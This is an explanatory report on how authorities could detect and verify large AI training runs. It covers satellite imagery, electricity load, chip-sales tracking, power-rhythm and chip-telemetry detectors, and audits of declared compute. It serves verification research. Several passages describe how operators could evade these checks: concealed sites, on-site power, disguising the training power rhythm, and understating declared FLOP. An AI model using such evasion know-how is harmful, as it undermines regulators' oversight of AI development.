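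Hosting companies, which rent out chips or data-centre space, are inspectors only in the sense that they can see a customer's hardware and power use. Their conflict of interest is commercial. The customer in the Super Micro case accounted for about 5% of the manufacturer's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A large AI developer can matter even more to its host, and some hosts, including Microsoft and Amazon, also own stakes in developers they serve. The Super Micro indictment suggests that staff within such a company may work against each other. It alleges that compliance staff stopped the shipments and that executives responsible for sales tried to restart them. Similarly, a host's engineers could notice an unreported training run and raise it internally, but the decision to report it could rest with the people who manage the customer's account.

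## Which signs of a large training run can be seen from outside?

Auditors, officials and hosting companies need permission to look inside a data centre. Anyone without access has to start from external signs, mainly heat, electricity use, some paperwork and chip sales. To judge whether a site matters, an official first has to convert a threshold in FLOP into a number of chips, a power supply and a length of time.

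### From FLOP to chips, megawatts and days

Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts express their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware as fast as one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. On paper, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and half that with the more precise 16-bit kind. Chips in a real run are slower because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A reasonable working figure is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or about 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak. A run then takes

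t = C / (n × 4 × 10^14)

where t is the time in seconds, C is the training compute and n is the number of H100-equivalents.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI treaty, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each. The conversions below use this ratio.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
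|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years |

At this rate, Meta's 16,000 chips would have needed about 69 days to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

A developer training a model in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 32,000 to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York. The smaller cluster draws roughly 3 MW and the larger one 32 MW. Satellite evidence is good above 10 MW and poor below it, so the larger cluster is more likely to be detected this way.

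### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

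Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling. Epoch AI measures the fans and units in an image, works out how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW.

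Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When its analysts mistook the type of cooling at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was obviously too high. The method also works only if the equipment is visible from above. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, but a single one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and that operators in hot, dry countries may put the substation indoors too.

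An image can sometimes show whether the equipment is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an entry on a site in Virginia, analysts judged one building operational because its cooling fans had left coloured streaks in the image, a sign that they were turning. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the company SatVu used a heat camera on a satellite to tell active from dormant parts of a large site by the warmth of its rooftop chillers and transformers, though that site was mining cryptocurrency, not training AI.

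### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how visible sites with 100,000 down to 100 H100-equivalents are, first assuming that nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 100,000 draws as much power as a small city and is hard to miss. A site with 10,000 is still conspicuous, though its computing equipment fits into about 2,000 square metres. Removing its 10 MW of heat usually takes a large chiller plant or an array of cooling towers. A large array stands out on a small building because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

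At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator no longer needs cooling towers and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also stand on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a site this small has no distinctive exterior features to photograph.

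The main experimental evidence comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence that the classifier can't find small sites, because one that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is partly just a round number. The perfect score above 10 MW is equally hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites. If there were only ten, a classifier that finds three-quarters of large data centres would still find all of them about one time in eighteen.

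They also do not give a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly flags. In a search of a whole country, this may matter more than the misses. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate over a million buildings would give officials about 10,000 false leads. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The safest reading is that outsiders can find large sites that aren't hidden, but nobody has shown that they can find small ones. A 90-day run at the European threshold would draw 3 MW, so its site would count as small.

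### Electricity load and its look-alikes

Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night, while a data centre draws a large, nearly constant amount of power around the clock. An official with access to an electricity company's records could look for customers with this pattern.

Many other electricity customers also draw 10 MW or more, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and some large hospital and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they are also halls full of chips with heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures that count 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. Judged by power alone, the average mine could be mistaken for a cluster of 75,000 H100-equivalents.

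At 1 MW, the sites that resemble a training run are more ordinary. Cold stores and supermarkets run refrigeration day and night, and telephone exchanges never close. At 100 kW, millions of customers in the United States have a comparable load.

The load and the satellite image are still more useful together than separately, because sites that are hard to tell apart by one can often be told apart by the other. A cold store may have a flat load like a data centre's, but it has loading bays and no row of large generators. A data centre disguised as a warehouse may look like one from above, but a real warehouse doesn't draw 10 MW at three in the morning. A cryptocurrency mine can resemble a data centre in both load and appearance, in which case an official needs another source, such as a permit or a visit.

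An operator can bypass the grid by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and they expect it to attract less suspicion as American policy encourages data centres to bring their own supply. But large generators can be visible from space. Epoch AI's analysts could pick out the gas turbines in a satellite image of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Turbines in the United States also need an air-quality permit. For a big site, on-site generation therefore mostly moves the evidence from the electricity company's records to satellite images and permit files. A small site needs only a small generator, which is much easier to overlook.

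### Permits and company records

Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit too. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often the owner, the address and building plans. Operators often size backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable, because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity than their peak load.

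Analysts often first learn of a site from news reports and company statements. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

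Permit records are most informative about companies that have nothing to hide. Only some local governments publish permits online, and practice varies even more between countries. Plans also change after permits are issued. The Federation of American Scientists found discrepancies between companies' announcements and images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, so it recommends using imagery as an independent check.

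#### How much have these methods found?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The unit is H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI counts a faster chip as more than one. The percentage appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which placed about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites.

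Coverage has since tripled. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it reached 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. So a good part of the computing power that nobody had located in 2025 was unfinished or not yet examined by researchers, rather than hidden.

For the same reason, the 46 per cent is not a detection probability. Epoch AI chooses which sites to study, starting with the largest, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Few owners of the sites it studies tried to avoid attention. The 96 sites on its list in late November had a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, or about 157 MW each. That average is nearly sixteen times the size at which Clymer's classifier stopped working. Epoch AI concedes that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount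 of computing. Its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* documents one of the smaller sites, which had 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW when analysts counted the cooling units on the roof. That would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

Coverage is also uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the September data, shows that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which reflects what researchers can verify from open sources rather than where companies are building.

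### Following the chips

Chip sales can be used to find computing capacity without looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone about a quarter.

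Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips from sales and spending data. It did not follow individual chips, as "traced" might suggest. Its *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from Nvidia's reported revenue and Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre sales go to the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI then divides that half among the buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies.

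Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to set a rough limit on secret computing. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could be no bigger than that. This limit is too loose to help with a reporting duty, because a million H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The limit is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range wider than the million thought to be unaccounted for. Its figure for China excludes smuggled chips, so some of the chips it counts under other owners may be in China.

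Sales records have other gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its data give no locations and that chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. A newer database, described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to estimate how many chips each country has, but not where in the country they are. The owner of the chips is also often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so sales records identify the companies they rent from, while the duty to notify the European Commission falls on the developer of the model.

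### What deliberate concealment changes

So far, owners have built their data centres in the open. An owner who wants to hide one can put it inside an ordinary industrial building, generate power on site, spread the cooling out, and keep the training network off the internet so that outsiders can't observe its traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They consider sites of either size mostly detectable if the owner doesn't conceal them.

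In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also think a state could probably hide a small cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about 6 MW, if it already had the chips. They were considering runs spread over many such clusters, but a single cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

More exotic sites seem to be worse places to hide a training run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site for a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would be technically possible but very hard to maintain and conspicuous to build, and that an ordinary industrial building would be easier. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help expose a disguised or underground site, but they have to be placed nearby,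 so officials can use them to confirm a suspicion they already have.

All this work concerns states that want to cheat on a treaty. A state can disguise a building project as a mine or a barracks, order its electricity company to stay quiet and close its airspace. A company that wants to avoid notifying Brussels or registering in Albany can't do any of this, and it needs planning permission, a power contract, builders and usually lenders. Anyone involved in these arrangements might reveal the project. Estimates of what a determined state could hide therefore overstate what an ordinary company could hide.

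But such a company has little reason to hide a data centre. It can build one openly, tell investors about it and withhold only that one of the models trained there passed the threshold.

### A visible data centre is not a reportable run

None of these signs shows whether a site is training a model or running models for customers, and the site can switch between the two overnight without moving any chips.

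Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an idea of how much room this leaves by estimating the computing capacity available to five leading developers at the end of 2025. These estimates and the same working rate as before give the time each developer would need to reach 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Time to 10^26 FLOP at full use |
|---|---|---|
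| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.7 days |

No developer could devote all its chips to one run, especially when the chips are at different sites. But even a tenth of SpaceXAI's capacity would reach the reporting threshold in 47 days. All five developers could have trained several reportable models in a year, so an official can't tell from their capacity whether they did. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 to serve its products, and an outsider can't distinguish that half from the rest.

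Capacity is much better evidence that a run did not happen than that one did. A company with access to 500 H100-equivalents would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an official can safely ignore it. Checking every known site and owner this way shortens the list of companies that an authority has to question. The check is most useful for new developers. If a little-known company suddenly occupies a 30 MW hall and has never notified anyone of a model, the authority has good reason to request information from it.

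Epoch AI often can't tell which developer is using a data center, because agreements between developers and cloud companies tend to be secret. Its entry *Google Omaha* covers a site with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. The site's owner is well established, but the entry lists Google DeepMind as the user with the label "speculative". To establish that a particular run took place, an official needs more direct evidence, such as readings from meters at the facility or the developer's own logs.

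### When a reportable run no longer needs a large site

Whether outsiders can find a site depends on its power use, while the law sets thresholds in FLOP, and the amount of computation per unit of power is rising. The Omaha site uses about 1.2 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 it will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Today, a 10 MW site would take an estimated 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and so about 290 days to reach 10^26. The projection covers a single site with Google's chips, but computation per unit of power will almost certainly rise elsewhere too.

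Better algorithms have a similar effect. The Institute for Law & AI cites an estimate that they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that continues, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years. Reaching it in 90 days would then require about 5,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000. With chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha, the run would draw little more than 2 MW, compared with 32 MW now.

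This won't necessarily make the existing thresholds harder to enforce against the largest developers, which will probably keep building enormous sites. But if legislators want to keep catching models with today's dangerous abilities as these need less compute to train, they would have to lower the threshold. Each reduction would bring in smaller sites that are harder to see, run by more companies. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would already ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs about 320 H100-equivalents, which draw about a third of a megawatt, roughly the load of a large supermarket. If legislators instead keep the current threshold, or raise it to follow the largest runs, the sites remain visible but more of the dangerous models fall below it.

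Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and Thiergart, therefore put more trust in tracking chips than in finding buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so an authority could record each new chip at the factory. This would work equally well for clusters of any size. But the records would start too late to cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by the end of 2025, and about 3,200 of these are enough for a 90-day run at the European threshold.

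## Can an inspector tell training from other work and check a declared figure?

An inspector with some access to a known data centre may put a meter on the supply cable, read data from the chips or examine the developer's records. The inspector may need to recognise undeclared training among the site's other work, or measure the computing used to train a declared model in case the developer understated it. Power readings look promising for recognising training, but they are a poor way to measure how much computing it used.

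### Why training has a rhythm

In a large run, thousands of chips work on one model in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of text, which takes a lot of power. The chips then exchange their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and start on the next batch. This cycle repeats about once per second, according to published measurements cited in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

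Power use has no such regular cycle when a model is serving customers, because requests arrive at random moments and the software adds new ones to the batch and drops finished ones at every step. Power still rises and falls, but over a broad range of frequencies.

The contrast grows with the number of chips. In a training run the chips speed up and slow down together, so 10,000 chips produce 10,000 times the swing of one. The swings of independent servers partly cancel out, so the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of servers, and 10,000 servers produce about 100 times the swing of one.

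### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

The beat can vary because every chip waits for the slowest, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat, but only 23 per cent when the frequency wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second.

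They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a wandering frequency. It cuts a five-minute power reading into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for the path from piece to piece with the highest score

V = [Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|] / N

where N is the number of pieces and k_j is the frequency the path occupies in piece j, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the same piece, and λ is a penalty for each step the path moves. A path scores well only if it stays on a strong frequency without jumping about. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of readings from sites without a large training run exceed it.

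Each simulated site ran one dominant job, either training or serving customers, alongside small training and fine-tuning jobs. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96 per cent of the dominant training runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so a billing meter that records consumption every half hour would be far too slow.

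Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility. They based their training signal on published measurements, but they devised their own signal for serving customers and have not checked it against recordings. On the single A100 chip they could measure, the beat was only about 0.4 per cent of the power draw. They expect a much deeper swing when many chips work together, which is plausible but still needs to be confirmed with a meter at a large site.

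The 1 per cent rate also depends on how closely a site's ordinary work resembles the simulation. An inspector could reset the threshold using recordings from the site, but would first have to know that nobody was training a large model when the recordings were made, which is what the inspection is supposed to determine.

### When the operator tries to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways that an operator who knows exactly how the detector works could disguise a run. In 43 of 46 settings, the detector still detected training in at least 95 per cent of the five-minute readings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73 per cent of the readings.

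But a large run lasts for weeks, so the operator has to stay hidden through thousands of readings. The researchers combined the readings in a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. Against the strongest disguise, the test caught 44 per cent of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching longer would not have helped.

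The disguise also makes the model learn less from the same amount of compute. When the researchers used it to train a small language model, they needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same performance. A less effective disguise required 267 per cent more. This extra compute also counts towards a threshold, so a model that would normally take 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP would end up just above 10^25.

The extra cost is more likely to deter a developer from disguising a large run than a small one. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for renting the chips was $7 million for 10^25 operations, so 93 per cent more would cost about $6.5 million. The invented company in the deterrence illustration saved $20 million by staying silent, so it would still save money after paying for the disguise. For a run ten times as large, the disguise would cost about $65 million, more than the company saved. But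 nobody knows how large the penalty would be for a leading model. The trial model had only 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, and careful tuning reduced the penalty to 81 per cent.

### What else has a beat?

The detector responds to any strong, steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent sources, including scientific programs that repeat the same calculation, requests that arrive at regular intervals, and large batches of text that a model processes offline. A chip's power controls can oscillate too. An inspector could list the known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to do so. Ordinary equipment that evens out a site's demand on the grid may weaken the signal, in which case the meter has to be placed closer to the chips.

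Training is also legal under the AI Act, which requires a notification only above 10^25 FLOP, whereas a treaty inspector who finds any training at a site declared to be serving customers may have found a violation. Many sites will surely train models below the European threshold. The detector can show how long the rhythm lasted, though not how much compute the run used. At the working rate used for the earlier estimates, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 29 days to reach the threshold. If the rhythm stops for good after ten days, the run was probably too small to report, unless it continued elsewhere, but a rhythm that lasts two months gives the authority good reason to ask for the developer's figures.

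### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's AI chips have built-in counters that measure their activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, without noticeably slowing the work. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, serving and unrelated work on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, then used the recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts new readings into training and everything else.

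The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. When they tested it on a family of disguises left out of the retraining, accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent for disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Disguises designed with that knowledge reduced accuracy to between 43 and 87 per cent.

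These results come from real chips, which makes them stronger evidence than a simulation, but the largest experiments used only eight chips at a time. Training on several chips was easier to recognise than training on one because the chips have to exchange data. That is encouraging for large runs, though the experiments were far smaller than a run on 10,000 chips.

An inspector can own and seal a meter on the supply cable, but has to trust the operator for the counter readings, because they pass through machines that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't alter the readings or replace them with recordings of innocent work. Guaranteeing this would take tamper-resistant hardware and signed messages, which today's chips don't reliably provide. The assumption is more reasonable when a developer rents chips from a hosting company, because the host controls the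 machines and the developer controls only the software it runs on them.

### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

The power meter's false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies to each five-minute reading. A day has 288 readings, so an innocent site sets off 2.9 false alarms a day on average. If the readings are independent, the chance of a day without one is 0.99^288, or about 5.5 per cent. An authority that watched 100 innocent sites, about as many as Epoch AI had listed in late November, would get some 105,000 false alarms a year.

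The problem is worse if an inspector judges individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent applies to 30-second windows, and a day contains 2,880 of them. A single chip doing other work would therefore set off about 88 false alarms a day.

The day-long test deals with this by weighing all the readings together. For each reading, it finds p, the share of innocent readings that score at least as high, and converts it into a factor

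e = 1 / (2√p).

If only 1 per cent of innocent readings score as high as the one observed, the factor is 5. If a quarter do, it is 1, and for more ordinary readings it is less than 1. The test multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. One reading with a factor of 5 is weak evidence, but five in a row give a product of 3,125. If the readings are independent, an innocent site has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the inspector watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 innocent sites set it off within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

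A test left running all year could be slow to detect training, because the product tends to shrink while a site is innocent. If a training run began in the sixth month, the product would have to grow from a tiny number. Restarting the test every day avoids this, but each restart brings another 0.1 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| When the authority acts | False alarms from 100 innocent sites in a day | In a year |
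|---|---|---|
| After any suspicious five-minute reading | 288 | 105,000 |
| After one alarm from the day-long test | 0.1 | 37 |
| After alarms on two days in a row | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Suppose that five of the 100 sites are hiding a large training run with the strongest disguise. The day-long test would probably find four of them on the first day. But over a year, about 29 of the 95 innocent sites would set off at least one alarm, so most suspected sites would be innocent. Requiring a second alarm the next day would clear nearly all the innocent sites.

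This works only for random errors. If an innocent site runs a job with a strong periodic pattern of its own, it will set off the alarm every day until the job ends. The last row of the table is therefore far too optimistic for such sites. Repeating the test will not clear them, so someone has to find out what the machines are doing.

So an alarm justifies asking a question, but it is much too weak to justify a fine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that ambiguous findings be handled in steps. The authority would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific point or demand a more intrusive check, and only later consider a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

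### Two estimates of a declared total

When a developer has declared a figure, the simplest check needs no sensors at all. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating the total in two ways and comparing the results. One uses the architecture of the model and is the formula 6ND, with the number of parameters and training tokens. The other uses the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

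where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. For language models this is usually between 20 and 60 per cent.

Suppose a developer declares a model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens. The formula 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The developer's records show that 8,000 H100 chips ran for 40 days, or about 3.46 million seconds. If the chips ran at an estimated 40 per cent of their peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware estimate is 8,000 × 10^15 × (3.46 × 10^6) × 0.4, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

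The developer may have understated the number of tokens or overestimated its utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, the hardware estimate drops to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. A developer that used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore declare slightly under 10^25 without the comparison looking suspicious. The comparison is too coarse to enforce the Commission's error margin of 30 per cent unless the records are good.

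With complete records, the estimates should be much closer. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 6ND gives a figure only about 6 per cent below a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. Its weakness is that the inspector must know the number format. If a run used 8-bit numbers, an inspector who assumed 16-bit ones would use half the correct peak speed. The method also cannot separate two jobs that shared the same chips.

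All these inputs come from the developer, so the comparison can expose mistakes and careless lies but not a consistent set of false records. An early forecast would make false records harder to produce. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice when they commit their chips to a run, usually within two weeks of the start. The notice would state the number of chips, expected utilisation, dataset size, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. A developer that later declared less than it had forecast would have to explain why its plans had changed.

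An authority could also compare a finished model's scores with its declared compute, and question the declaration if the model scores far better than that compute would suggest. But a high score could come from better algorithms rather than undeclared compute.

### Why electricity is a weak measure of compute

Every operation uses energy, so a sealed electricity meter ought to provide an independent check. The energy a site uses over a period is

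E = rC + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. An inspector who knew r and E₀ could calculate C from the meter reading.

But r varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on A100 chips, a 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the number format, and some from the values the chip was multiplying. Even within the 16-bit format, energy per operation varied by a factor of two. The operator controls both the format and the values, and the meter doesn't show either.

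They then calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that an electricity reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machines could do at peak speed in the declared format. Hidden work needs energy that could pass for the energy of the declared work, and it needs chip time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work gives more cover but leaves less time, and the worst case comes when it takes up 42 per cent of capacity. The share is then 1.16, so the meter can't exclude more hidden work than the machines' entire declared-format capacity. (It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.)

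This worst case assumes that everything favours the operator at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. But the researchers constructed a schedule that could hide a share of at least 0.41. If the inspector can also repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose several other restrictions, the share falls to 0.059. These figures come from a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and nobody has yet repeated them on newer chips or on a whole cluster.

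### Accounting for every chip-hour

An inspector can try to show that an operator's chips had no time for hidden work, instead of measuring that work. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector verifies as many entries as possible. The inspector must then show that the remaining chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) are too few for a reportable run. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and call the last step "non-trivial".

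Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. The table compares this with the chip-hours available over 90 days at sites of different sizes.

| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in 90 days | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.6 million | 32% | More than the site has |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 3.2% | 32% |
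| 1,000,000 | 2.16 billion | 0.3% | 3.2% |

At a site with 10,000 chips, the inspector needs to account for just over two-thirds of the chip-hours to rule out a run at the European threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, the share rises to almost 97 per cent. Ruling out a run this way is therefore hardest at the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find from outside.

Electricity readings can't rule out hidden work above the European threshold at large sites. If the best result for the A100 also held for the H100, a meter at the 10,000-chip site could limit undetected work over 90 days to about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. At the 100,000-chip site, the limit would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. Baker and colleagues consider outside sensors suitable mainly where an agreement can tolerate a fairly large amount of unexplained computing.

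### Repeating part of the work

A register is useful only if its entries are true. The proposal for checking them comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep enough information to show an inspector how the run produced those weights, and the authority would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips.

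The inspector then repeats parts of the run, using the developer's code and data to train the model from one snapshot to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. The weights should match approximately but probably not exactly, because large computations on many chips rarely repeat exactly. A developer that declared only half its training would have to explain how the model got from one snapshot to another in too few steps.

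Only a sample is necessary. If a fraction f of the segments in a run are false and the inspector repeats k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Twenty checks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment if 10 per cent of the segments were false, but only an 18 per cent chance if 1 per cent were. If the run had 1,000 segments, 20 checks would use 2 per cent of the original compute. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is about six days on 1,000 H100s.

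These probabilities hold only if repeating a segment always exposes a lie, and a developer may be able to fabricate snapshots that pass. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems and call for further tests. Repeating segments also proves only that the declared work took place. To rule out undeclared work, the inspector must also account for the remaining chip-hours, and at many large sites much of that time goes to serving customers. Verifying that use would mean repeating a sample of the answers given to customers, which would bring their data into the inspection.

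Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to avoid much of this checking. If the operator limits how much data can pass between groups of chips, each group can still serve customers but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. An inspector would have to check the cables and network equipment but would not need to see any code. This suits a site that claims to do no large-scale training, but it doesn't help check whether a site that trains legally has understated its total.

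### Trade secrets and legal access

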